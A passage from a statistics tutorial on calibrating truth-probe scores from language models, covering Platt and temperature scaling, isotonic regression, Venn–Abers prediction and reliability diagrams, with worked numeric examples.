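4. Halve that change until it reduces the loss by enough, apply it, and return to step 2. Stop when both sums are smaller than 0.00001.

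With labels of 0 and 1, A in the example starts at 0 and moves to 0.471, then 0.578, then 0.597 in three steps. Fitting Platt scaling sets the sum of p − y to zero, so its outputs average 0.55, the share of true claims. Temperature scaling lacks this balance property, and its outputs average 0.70.

Lin and colleagues wrote their routine because the pseudo-code that Platt published in 1999 had several faults. Its rule for choosing step sizes did not guarantee convergence, and the loop that computed the loss used the last example's label for every example. It also calculated 1 − p by subtraction. When p is very close to 1, the computer rounds the result to zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Platt's code substituted −200 in such cases. With z = A·s + B, Lin and colleagues rewrite the loss for one claim as

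(1 − y)·z + ln(1 + e^(−z)) if z ≥ 0, and −y·z + ln(1 + e^z) otherwise

This equals the original loss but involves neither 1 − p nor a large exponential. After correcting the mistake in Platt's loop, they tested both routines on two datasets with 110 settings each. On one dataset the results were the same. On the other, Platt's version averaged 589 overflow errors per fit and ended with a slightly higher loss. The same errors can easily occur with probes, because a probe trained on separable data can produce very large logits.

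The signs of A and B depend on the software. Platt, and later Lin and colleagues, write the map as 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)), which reverses both signs. In this form, the Platt fit in the table above has A = −0.597 and B = 1.984, and a useful probe has a negative A. LIBSVM, a support vector machine library that includes the Newton routine, uses this form.

A logistic regression routine can also fit Platt scaling, with the logit as its only input. Berta and colleagues do this with scikit-learn and turn off its default penalty on large weights. The penalty makes little difference when the logits have a spread of several units, but it can ruin the fit when the logits are small. If the two logits in the example were 0.01 and 0.07, the correct A would be 59.7, but the default penalty (C = 1) would reduce it to about 1.03 and give outputs of 0.54 and 0.56. This problem is most likely to affect difference-of-means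 probes, because the scale of their scores is arbitrary.

### Softened targets

Platt did not fit his curve to labels of exactly 0 and 1. If the calibration set has N+ true claims and N− false ones, he replaced the labels with

(N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2) for true claims and 1/(N− + 2) for false claims

*Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) notes that these values follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. Suppose claims of a certain kind have an unknown chance of being true, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally plausible at first. After N+ such claims have all turned out true, the chance that the next one is true is (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2).

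The example has 55 true claims and 45 false ones, so the targets are 56/57 = 0.982 and 1/47 = 0.021. The average target is 0.214 in the lower group and 0.886 in the upper one, so Platt scaling now returns about 0.21 and 0.89 instead of 0.20 and 0.90. A falls to 0.560 and B rises to −1.864. Mislabeling about 2% of each class would have the same effect, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. If true claims are rare, however, their target can be well below 1. With only five true claims, it is 6/7, or 0.857.

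Softening matters most when some threshold separates all the true calibration claims from all the false ones, because A would then grow without limit with ordinary labels. Softened targets keep A finite because every claim counts partly as true and partly as false, so the loss would become infinite if any probability reached 0 or 1. Suppose the 50 claims at logit 1 were all false and the 50 at logit 7 were all true. The targets and outputs would both be 0.019 and 0.981, and A would be 1.31. With only five claims in each group, the outputs would be closer to 0.5, at 0.14 and 0.86.

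Temperature scaling fails in a similar way when every true claim in the calibration set has a positive logit and every false claim has a negative one. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. A small set can easily meet this condition by chance. If a probe classifies 90% of claims correctly, a calibration set of 20 independent claims has a 12% chance of containing no errors. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies, requiring T to be at least 1 so that calibration never makes the probe more confident, and a form of smoothing similar to Platt's. Smoothing seems better for probes, because a heavily regularised probe can be under-confident and need a T below 1.

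LIBSVM softens the targets, while a plain logistic regression routine does not. Two people can therefore run "Platt scaling" on the same small calibration set and get noticeably different probabilities, so a report should state which version it used.

### Why a sigmoid

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, whose scores measure how far a case is from a boundary and on which side. His paper, *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, discusses earlier attempts that modelled each class's scores with a normal distribution. The sigmoid follows from this model if the two distributions have the same variance.

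Suppose that true claims have scores with mean m₁, false claims have scores with mean m₀, both distributions are normal with variance v, and a share π of all claims are true. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim with score s is true are the prior odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the ratio of the two densities at s. Taking logarithms gives

ln(π/(1 − π)) + [(s − m₀)² − (s − m₁)²] / (2v)

When the squares are expanded, the s² terms cancel, and what remains is a straight line in s:

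A = (m₁ − m₀)/v

B = ln(π/(1 − π)) − (m₁² − m₀²)/(2v)

A is large when the class means are far apart compared with the variance. The base rate affects only B. Since (m₁² − m₀²)/(2v) equals A times the midpoint between the two means, a claim that scores at the midpoint has a probability equal to the base rate.

Temperature scaling assumes more than Platt scaling because it requires B = 0. By the formula for B, the midpoint multiplied by A must then equal the log-odds of the base rate. If half the claims are true, the midpoint must be zero. Berta and colleagues derive the same condition and see no reason to expect it to hold in practice. It may hold roughly for a logistic regression probe whose training set had the same base rate as the calibration set, because the probe's constant already sets the zero point. The condition will usually fail for a difference-of-means probe with no constant.

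If the variances differ, the s² terms no longer cancel. With variance v₁ for true claims and v₀ for false ones, the log-odds contain the extra term

(1/(2v₀) − 1/(2v₁)) × s²

and the probability no longer rises steadily with the score. Suppose that half the claims are true, that true claims have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and that false claims have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability is lowest at a score of −1, where it is 0.10, and then rises again for lower scores, reaching 0.77 at −4. Such low scores are rare in both classes, but the wider distribution produces more of them. Platt considered this reversal a defect of the model with two variances. He also objected that the scores of each class often aren't normal.

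One earlier method used a single variance but fixed the probability at 0.5 for a score of zero, which left one free parameter, as in temperature scaling. Platt objected that one parameter may not be enough to match the true probabilities. He instead fit the two-parameter sigmoid directly to the labels, without modeling the class distributions. He chose the sigmoid because the score densities he plotted looked exponential between the margins. The logarithm of an exponential density is linear in s, so the log-odds are again linear.

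Fitting directly to the labels can give quite different results from estimating means and variances. In the 100-claim example, the average logit is 5.91 for true claims and 1.67 for false claims, with a pooled variance of 4.55. With these values, the formulas above give A = 0.93 and B = −3.33, and the outputs are 0.08 and 0.96. The direct fit gives the correct outputs, 0.20 and 0.90. The formulas' outputs are much too extreme because the logits take only two values, so their distribution is far from normal.

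The sigmoid in Platt scaling is correct whenever the log-odds are a linear function of the score. Normal scores with equal variance in the two classes meet this condition, but so do many other pairs of distributions, so users learn little from checking the score distributions for normality. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes Platt scaling as assuming normal scores with equal variance, and argues that its effectiveness depends heavily on that assumption. Berta and colleagues reject this common description, and the example supports them.

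Temperature scaling became popular much later. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, presented it as the simplest extension of Platt scaling to neural networks that choose among many classes. A full version of Platt scaling multiplies the class logits by a matrix, which has 10,000 entries when there are 100 classes and overfits badly. When they instead fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were nearly equal, so a single multiplier did almost as well. Temperature scaling has little of this advantage for a truth probe, because with one logit per claim, Platt scaling has only two parameters and temperature scaling removes just one.

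Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. Cox multiplied the log-odds of yes/no forecasts by a fitted number, equivalent to 1/T, and tested whether that number differed from 1. If it was between 0 and 1, he described the forecasts as varying too much. In the 100-claim example, the number is 0.25.

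### Logits as input

The input to either method should be the logit s, not the probability p = sigmoid(s). Some software converts probabilities back to logits, but other software applies the sigmoid directly to its input. If given p, the second kind computes sigmoid(A·p + B), which applies the sigmoid twice.

This mistake may not show up in a small test. In the example, fitting this map to the raw probabilities 0.731 and 0.999 gives A = 13.4 and B = −11.2, and the outputs are again exactly 0.20 and 0.90. But for a new claim with a logit of 4, and so a raw probability of 0.982, the map gives 0.88, while Platt scaling on the logit gives 0.60. Also, since p cannot exceed 1, the map's output cannot exceed 0.901, however high the logit. Platt scaling on the logit would give 0.98 for a logit of 10.

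Platt scaling fitted to probabilities also cannot leave already calibrated probabilities unchanged. With logits as input, A = 1 and B = 0 reproduce the raw probability exactly, but no choice of A and B makes sigmoid(A·p + B) equal to p everywhere. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore warn that logistic calibration makes an already calibrated classifier worse, which applies to the version fitted to probabilities. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found in simulations that converting probabilities to logits before fitting largely fixed the poor results of the traditional version.

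It is best to save the logits when running the probe, because recovering them from probabilities can lose information. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and converting that 1 back gives an infinite logit. Berta and colleagues limit the recovered logits to about ±90 so that the fit can run, but all claims whose probabilities rounded to 1 still get the same score.

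### Signs of a bad fit

The first thing to check is the fitted slope, A. If A is negative, higher-scoring claims in the calibration set are less likely to be true. The cause may be reversed labels, a split that puts near-copies with opposite labels on different sides, or a probe that does not transfer to these claims. Using the map would then reverse the probe's ranking. If A is close to zero, the map gives every claim roughly the base rate, and the probe does not rank these claims by likelihood of being true.

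Whether A is close to zero depends on the scale of the scores. An A of 0.01 is a substantial slope if the scores range over several hundred. The standard error of A, which comes from inverting the matrix of second derivatives at the minimum, is a better guide. In the example it is 0.10, so A = 0.597 is clearly above 0 and clearly below 1, which confirms that the raw scores are too spread out. The standard error of B is 0.42, so B = −1.98 is clearly different from 0, which rules out temperature scaling. These standard errors are too small if several claims share a fact.

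Some software hides a negative slope by constraining the slope A to be positive. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) defines Platt scaling with A > 0 and enforces this by writing A as e^α and fitting α. When the best slope is negative, such a routine moves A towards zero and returns a map with no obvious sign of a problem. Fitting once without the constraint reveals the negative slope.

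Temperature scaling can also fail when the probe ranks claims well. Suppose that of 50 claims with a logit of 1, two are true, and of 50 with a logit of 7, 12 are true. The probe is informative, and Platt scaling gives the two groups probabilities of 0.04 and 0.24. But all the logits are positive and most of the claims are false, so the log loss keeps falling as T grows, and every probability approaches 0.5. A very large T may therefore mean only that the zero point is wrong, not that the probe is useless.

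Both methods are sensitive to a few extreme scores because the loss on a confident error grows in proportion to the logit. Adding one claim labeled false with a logit of 30 to the original 100 claims lowers A from 0.60 to 0.39 and changes the outputs for the two main groups from 0.20 and 0.90 to 0.28 and 0.80. If that claim is actually true, one wrong label has made the probabilities for all the other claims less accurate. A user should check how much the fit changes when the most extreme scores are left out. If it changes a lot, those labels need checking, along with a random sample of the rest.

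### Choosing T by calibration error

Choosing the T with the lowest ECE is unsound, because a map can have an ECE of zero while its probabilities are wrong for every claim. With T = 19.8, the outputs in the example are 0.51 and 0.59. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average output is 0.55 and 55% of the claims are true, so the ECE is zero. But 20% of the claims given 0.51 are true, and 90% of those given 0.59 are true. With fifteen bins, the two groups fall into different bins, and the ECE of the same probabilities is 0.31.

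Log loss is computed without bins, and this kind of averaging does not improve it. Log loss is 0.64 at T = 19.8 and 0.56 at T = 4.06.

Mattei and Loureiro also describe expectation consistency, which chooses T so that the average confidence equals the accuracy. They report that it is competitive with log loss and can do better on some synthetic data. But in the 100-claim example, it also gives T = 19.8. All the logits are positive, so the accuracy is 55%, and the average confidence can only come down to 0.55 if both outputs are flattened. The rule therefore works only if the zero point is roughly right.

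### When the curve is not a sigmoid

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of being true rise linearly with the logit. The 100-claim example cannot test this because it has only two groups, and a straight line fits any two points. Suppose the researcher labels another 50 claims, all with a logit of 4. The fitted map gives them a probability of 0.60, so about 30 should be true, and sampling error would rarely move the count by more than 7. If 45 turned out to be true, no choice of A and B would fit all three groups. With real scores, the user can divide the claims into a few groups by logit and plot the log-odds of the observed frequency in each group against its average logit. If the points clearly follow a curve, a more flexible map is needed.

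Beta calibration adds one parameter. Its formula is

sigmoid(a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p) + c)

where p is the raw probability. As Silva Filho and colleagues explain, it comes from modelling the raw probabilities of each class with beta distributions, which are confined to the range from 0 to 1, instead of normal ones. If a = b, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on the logit. If they differ, the map has one slope for low scores and another for high scores. When s is very negative, ln p is close to s and ln(1 − p) is close to 0, so the slope is a. When s is large and positive, the slope is b. Beta calibration therefore suits a probe that is over-confident about true claims but not about false ones. Requiring a and b to be at least zero keeps the map from decreasing.

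In beta calibration, the slope always changes around a logit of zero. If nearly all the logits are positive, as in the example, the data barely constrain a, and beta calibration is hardly more flexible than Platt scaling. Running Platt scaling first and applying beta calibration to its output moves the change of slope to a more useful point.

Quadratic scaling instead adds a squared term:

sigmoid(C·s² + A·s + B)

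This is the curve that follows from normal scores with unequal variances. Platt rejected the model in 1999 because the probability can fall as the score rises, but Berta and colleagues propose the curve as a calibration map. They fit all three parameters by minimizing log loss instead of computing them from class means and variances. An ordinary logistic regression routine can fit them with s and s² as inputs. The curve turns at s = −A/(2C). If that point lies outside the range of the probe's scores, the map keeps the order of the claims. Otherwise, it reverses the order of some claims, and the user has to decide whether the reversal is real or comes from a handful of labels at one end of the range.

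## Fitting isotonic regression

Isotonic regression has no formula for the curve. It assumes only that claims with higher logits are at least as likely to be true as claims with lower ones, and among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one closest to the labels. If claim i has logit sᵢ and label yᵢ, the fitted map g minimises

Σ (g(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

subject to g(sᵢ) ≤ g(sⱼ) whenever sᵢ ≤ sⱼ. Dividing this sum by the number of claims gives the Brier score, so no other non-decreasing map has a lower Brier score on the calibration set.

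The same map also has the lowest log loss, because it gives the maximum likelihood estimates. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues showed this in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* (1955) and described a way to compute the map. One of their applications was bioassay, where a higher dose makes a response more likely. Zadrozny and Elkan applied the method to classifier scores in 2002.

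### Pooling adjacent violators

The standard algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, starts from the raw labels and averages them wherever they are out of order:

1. Sort the claims by logit. Put claims with identical logits into one block, and make every other claim a block of its own. The value of a block is the share of its claims that are true.
2. Look for two neighbouring blocks where the one with the lower logits has the higher value. These are the violators.
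3. Merge them into one block and recompute its value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values never fall from one block to the next.

Each merge removes one block, so the algorithm always finishes. Vovk and Petej (2012) show in *Venn-Abers Predictors* that every fitted value equals the share of true claims among the claims that receive it.

Suppose a calibration set has ten claims with logits from −4 to 5 and the labels 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1. The third label (1) is higher than the fourth (0), so those two claims merge into a block with value 1/2. That value is higher than the fifth label (0), so the fifth claim joins the block and its value falls to 1/3. The seventh label (1) is higher than the eighth (0), so those claims merge into a block with value 1/2. The sixth label (1) is higher than that, so the sixth claim joins the block and its value rises to 2/3. After these four merges, the values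 are in order.

| Logit | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Platt scaling | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The last row shows Platt scaling fitted to the same claims with ordinary labels, which gives A = 0.44 and B = −0.22.

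The algorithm uses only the order of the logits, so doubling them or replacing them with raw probabilities would give the same ten fitted values. The choice of input matters much less than for Platt scaling, as long as rounding has not turned different logits into identical probabilities.

### A fit that always looks good

On the ten calibration claims, the log loss is 0.67 for the raw probabilities, 0.54 for Platt scaling and 0.38 for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression can't have a higher loss than the other methods on the calibration set, because it finds the non-decreasing function of the logit with the lowest loss there, and raw probabilities, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are all non-decreasing functions of the logit. This would be true even if the labels were shuffled, so a lower loss on the calibration set is no evidence that the map is better.

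In the example, isotonic regression even improves AUROC. Before pooling, 20 of the 25 true–false pairs are in the right order, an AUROC of 0.80. The isotonic outputs have an AUROC of 0.88, counting ties as half right. All five wrongly ordered pairs involve the third claim or the eighth. Pooling turns four of them into ties and creates no ties among the correctly ordered pairs.

A ROC curve plots the share of true claims above each threshold against the share of false claims above it, and AUROC is the area under it. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, proved that isotonic regression replaces the curve with its convex hull, which produces this gain by filling in every dent. On new claims the dents are in different places, so the gain may disappear or become a loss.

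The fit is sensitive to individual claims. If we leave out the third claim, which is true and has a logit of −2, the four lowest remaining claims are all false. The refitted map then gives 0 at a logit of −2, so the log loss on the third claim is infinite. The same happens at the other end if we leave out the eighth claim.

### Outputs of exactly 0 and 1

In the full example, isotonic regression gives the two lowest-scoring claims a probability of 0 and the two highest a probability of 1. Each value is based on only two labels. If 78% of claims with such low scores were true, two drawn at random would still both be false about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of true claims is 78%. Platt scaling gives the two lowest claims 0.12 and 0.17 because it fits its curve to all ten labels.

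Outputs of exactly 0 and 1 are normal with isotonic regression. If the lowest-scoring calibration claim is false, its value of 0 cannot exceed its neighbour's, so the algorithm never merges it. Likewise, if the highest-scoring claim is true, it keeps its value of 1. If the probe ranks claims well, the fit will usually include both values.

A single true claim with a stated probability of 0 makes the average log loss infinite. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, argue that isotonic regression is almost certain to produce such a case eventually, because some new cases will score below everything in the calibration set, and in a large enough test set one of them will be positive. In one of their experiments, logistic regression trained on 4,000 cases and calibrated with isotonic regression on another 1,000 still had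 infinite log loss.

An output of 0 or 1 also can't be adjusted later for a different base rate. The adjustment adds a constant to the log-odds, which are infinite at 0 and 1, so the output doesn't change.

### Ties, gaps and scores out of range

The flat stretches discard ranking information. The claims with logits 1, 2 and 3 all get 2/3, although a logit of 3 may well be better evidence than a logit of 1. Someone who can review only the most doubtful claims can't use the probabilities to choose among tied ones. The scikit-learn guide describes such ties as within the uncertainty of the predictions, and recommends the sigmoid method to anyone who needs to keep the ranking. Storing the logit with each probability and using it to break ties also keeps the ranking.

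The algorithm fits values only at the logits in the calibration set, so the user needs a rule for logits in between. Any value between the two neighbouring fitted values keeps the map non-decreasing. For a new claim with a logit of 0.6, the neighbouring fitted values are 1/3 at logit 0 and 2/3 at logit 1. Carrying the lower value forward gives 0.33, and linear interpolation, which Silva Filho and colleagues describe, gives 0.53. Vovk and Petej's implementation uses the value at the nearest calibration score, which gives 0.67. The rules differ most where calibration claims are sparse and the fitted values jump.

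A logit outside the range of the calibration logits usually gets the fitted probability at the nearest end of that range. In the example, a logit of 6 and a logit of 30 both get a probability of 1. Scikit-learn's `IsotonicRegression` returns NaN (not a number) for logits outside the range by default, and setting `out_of_bounds="clip"` makes it use the end values instead.

### Where a free shape helps

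Despite these faults, isotonic regression can fit some patterns that a sigmoid cannot. The Platt scaling example had 50 claims at a logit of 1 (20% true) and 50 at a logit of 7 (90% true). If we add 50 claims at a logit of 4, also 90% true, the frequency of true claims rises with the logit and then levels off. Isotonic regression matches all three groups, returning 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90 at logits of 1, 4 and 7. Platt scaling refitted to all 150 claims returns 0.27, 0.77 and 0.97. More labels would not reduce these errors, because a sigmoid with a positive slope has to keep rising.

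A plateau like this could arise if the language model holds some false beliefs as firmly as its true ones. The probe would then give high logits to both, and the share of true claims would level off below 1. Isotonic regression can also correct a probe that is over-confident about true claims but not about false ones, even if the user doesn't know this in advance.

Vovk and colleagues describe an extreme example in which a support vector machine with a sufficiently flexible kernel and enough data gives nearly every case a score close to −1 or +1, whatever its true probability. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best sigmoid can do little more than give 0.25 to one cluster and 0.75 to the other. Its log loss is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the true probabilities. Vovk and colleagues see no such obstacle for isotonic regression. A linear probe is much less flexible,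 so its scores need not cluster in this way.

Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, which also protects the map against extreme scores. In the 100-claim example, adding one claim with a logit of 30 and a false label pulled both of Platt scaling's outputs towards 0.5. With isotonic regression, the new claim merges with the group at 7, whose value falls to 45/51, or 0.88, while the lower group stays at 0.20.

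The one remaining assumption, that the share of true claims never falls as the logit rises, can fail. If two groups of claims were the same size, and 90% of those at a logit of 4 were true but only 70% of those at 7, isotonic regression would give both groups 0.80. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) calls this monotonicity assumption the method's key limitation and proposes a calibrator that relaxes it. If the probe ranks claims backwards throughout, isotonic regression merges them all into one block at the base rate. Platt scaling would reveal the reversal through a negative slope, so it is worth fitting as a check even if isotonic regression supplies the final map.

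### Clipping and dummy claims

The simplest way to handle outputs of 0 and 1 is clipping, which replaces 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. Silva Filho and colleagues describe it as common practice. Clipping makes the log loss finite, but the result depends on ε. If a true claim gets an output of 0, its log loss is 4.6 when ε is 0.01 and 13.8 when ε is 0.000001. In a test set of 200 claims, that one error adds 0.02 or 0.07 to the average log loss, which can be enough to change which method looks better. Anyone who reports log loss for isotonic regression should therefore state ε.

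Clipping also uses the same ε regardless of the amount of evidence, whether the bottom block consists of two false claims or 200. Vovk and Petej call modifications that prevent outputs of 0 and 1 "somewhat arbitrary".

A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested a correction that shrinks as the evidence grows. Before fitting, it adds two dummy claims, one labelled true with a score of minus infinity and one labelled false with a score of plus infinity. If the 200 lowest claims are all false, their fitted probability becomes 1/201 instead of 0. With few labels, the effect is large. In the ten-claim example, the labels in the bottom block become 1 0 0 and those in the top block become 1 1 0, so the first five claims all get 1/3 and the last five all get 2/3.

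### Centred isotonic regression

*Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) removes most of the flat stretches. The method pools claims in almost the same way, then replaces each block with a single point at the block's average score and joins the points with straight lines. In the example, the block with logits −2, −1 and 0 becomes a point at −1 with value 1/3, and the block with logits 1, 2 and 3 becomes a point at 2 with value 2/3. The claims at 1, 2 and 3 now get 0.56, 0.67 and 0.83 instead of all getting 0.67.

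Oron and Flournoy designed centred isotonic regression for dose-response studies and tested it in simulations with five doses and 20 to 80 observations. When the true curve was smooth and the two methods gave different estimates, the centred version had about half the squared error of ordinary isotonic regression. When the true curve was a staircase, the centred version had 1.3 to 2.2 times the squared error of the ordinary one, so it is a poor choice for a probe whose true curve has a plateau. Probe logits also rarely repeat, unlike doses, so the gain may be a different size for probes.

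The centred version has three other drawbacks. The average output in a block no longer equals the share of true claims there. The positions of the points also depend on the score values, so logits and raw probabilities give different curves. Finally, the method leaves runs of identical labels at the ends unchanged, so it can still output 0 and 1, and a user who wants finite log loss still has to clip the outputs.

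### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction deals with the thin evidence at the ends by reporting a range. "Abers" comes from the initials of the five authors of the 1955 paper: Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman. For each new claim, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the new claim's logit s with the frozen probe.
2. Add the claim to the calibration set with the label 0, fit isotonic regression and read off the value at s. Call it p₀.
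3. Change the label to 1, fit again and read off the value at s. Call it p₁.
4. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁.

Suppose a new claim has a logit of 6, above all ten calibration claims. If it is labeled 0, the fit pools it with the two true claims below it, so p₀ = 2/3. If it is labeled 1, it stays at the top, so p₁ = 1. Ordinary isotonic regression would give 1 without showing how little data supports that value. Because the fit always includes the new claim, the method needs no rule for scores that fall between calibration scores or outside their range.

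Vovk and colleagues show how to avoid fitting two regressions for each new claim by computing all possible answers in advance. Each claim then needs only a quick search through the sorted calibration scores.

Users who need one number can merge the two. Vovk and Petej choose the p that has the same extra log loss whichever label turns out to be correct, compared with having reported p₁ for a true claim or p₀ for a false one. Setting ln p₁ − ln p equal to ln(1 − p₀) − ln(1 − p) gives

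p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

For the interval from 2/3 to 1, the merged value is 0.75. The merged value always lies between 1/(N− + 2) and (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2), where N− and N+ are the numbers of false and true calibration claims, so it is never 0 or 1. These limits are the same as Platt's softened targets.

| Logit of new claim | Isotonic, interpolated | With dummy claims | Centred | Venn–Abers interval | Venn–Abers, merged | Platt scaling |
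|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The intervals are wide because there are only ten labels. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that they shrink to a point as the calibration set grows, since one extra label then hardly changes the fit. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the width as a measure of uncertainty about the calibrated probability, not about the claim itself. If the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51, the probability is well determined, but the claim is about as likely to be true as false.

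### What Venn–Abers guarantees

The guarantee applies to a quantity P, which equals p₁ if the new claim is true and p₀ if it is false, so P cannot be computed until the claim's truth is known. P is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among the cases where P equals v, a fraction v are true. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves this for any number of calibration claims, provided that the probe was trained beforehand on other data and that the calibration claims and the new claim are exchangeable. Claims are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one population.

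The proof considers the case where the procedure adds the new claim to the fitting set with its correct label. Each fitted value is the share of true claims in its block. Because the claims are exchangeable, the new claim is equally likely to be any member of its block, so its chance of being true equals that share.

This guarantee does not imply that p₀, p₁ or the merged value is calibrated, or that the claim's true probability lies in the interval with some stated confidence. An interval from 0 to 1 for every claim would satisfy the guarantee, because P would then equal the label. Vovk and Petej point out that a method can also satisfy it while ignoring the scores. With five true claims out of ten, such a method would report 5/11 and 6/11 for every new claim. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the interval is narrow and the probe ranks claims well.

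It also averages over the random choice of calibration set. If a user applies one calibration set to thousands of claims and that set happens to be a poor one, the errors will recur across all of them.

Truth-probe data can easily violate the exchangeability condition. Claims are not exchangeable if the calibration set contains several paraphrases of each fact and the new claim is about a new fact. Using one claim per fact fixes this. The condition also fails if the new claims cover new topics or have a different base rate, or if the calibration set reuses the probe's training claims. Vovk and Petej construct an example in which a version of the method that reuses training data for calibration is badly wrong.

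With few labels, Vovk and colleagues suggest a cross-fitted version. It computes an interval from each fold and merges them with

p = GM(p₁) / (GM(1 − p₀) + GM(p₁))

where GM is the geometric mean over the folds. They have no proof that this version keeps the guarantee, although their experiments suggest good calibration.

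## Judging the result with reliability diagrams, calibration error and Brier scores

After freezing the calibration map, the researcher applies the probe and the map to the test claims and compares the resulting probabilities with the labels. A reliability diagram shows where the probabilities are wrong. Calibration error and the Brier score each reduce the result to one number, which makes probes easy to compare. However, these numbers can make a useless probe look good or a good one look faulty.

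### Building and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often claims are true against their stated probability. Few claims share exactly the same probability, so the usual method groups them:

1. Sort the test claims by probability and divide them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. For each bin, compute the average probability, the share of claims that are true and the number of claims.
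3. Plot the share of true claims against the average probability, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal.
4. Add an error bar and a count to each point, or draw a histogram of the probabilities below the plot.

Some diagrams place each point at the midpoint of its bin instead of at the bin's average predicted probability, which can hide miscalibration. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a classifier gives four cases a probability of 0, and one of them is positive. It gives four others a probability of 1, and three are positive. With two bins, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, so both points fall exactly on the diagonal although both probabilities are off by 0.25.

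A point below the diagonal means the stated probability is too high. An over-confident probe has points below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, so its curve is flatter than the diagonal. An under-confident probe has a steeper curve. If all the points lie on one side of the diagonal, the constant is probably wrong, for example because the base rate has changed. In the 100-claim example, the raw probabilities give points at (0.73, 0.20) and (0.999, 0.90). Both are below the diagonal, so rescaling the logits alone will probably not be enough.

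The error bars show which gaps could be due to chance. They are often Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated from the binomial distribution. For 10 true claims out of 50, the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.34, and for 45 out of 50 it runs from 0.78 to 0.97. Both raw probabilities lie outside their intervals. After temperature scaling, the upper group's output of 0.85 is inside its interval, but the lower group's 0.56 is still far outside.

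Another method puts the bars around the diagonal. The researcher resamples the probe's outputs, randomly labels each one true with the probability the probe gave it, recomputes the diagram, and repeats this many times. The spread of the simulated points shows how far a perfectly calibrated probe's points would fall from the diagonal by chance. For 50 claims scored at 0.73, the 95% range is about 0.61 to 0.85. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call these consistency bands, to distinguish them from confidence bands, which are drawn around the observed frequencies. Both kinds assume that the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable, so they are too narrow when the test set contains paraphrases of the same fact.

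### Expected calibration error

ECE averages the vertical gaps in the diagram, weighting each bin by its share of the claims:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

Here N is the number of test claims, n_b the number in bin b, ȳ_b the share of them that are true and p̄_b their average probability. For the raw probabilities in the 100-claim example, the gaps between ȳ_b and p̄_b are 0.531 and 0.099. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.315. Temperature scaling reduces it to 0.21 and Platt scaling to 0. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and can depend entirely on a bin with one or two claims.

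Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts. They suit a diagram, but a probe's raw probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1, so most claims land in the two outermost bins and the rest are nearly empty. A top bin from 0.9 to 1 also mixes claims at 0.91 with claims at 0.999, which have very different odds. Equal-count bins put the same number of claims in each bin, so every gap is estimated from the same amount of data. However, a bin in a sparse region can be very wide, letting errors in opposite directions cancel inside it.

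The choice of bins can change the result greatly, as it did for the temperature of 19.8 in the 100-claim example. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, that changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. Bao and colleagues used ten equal-count bins for their truth probes, so their ECEs are not directly comparable with those of a paper that uses 15 equal-width bins.

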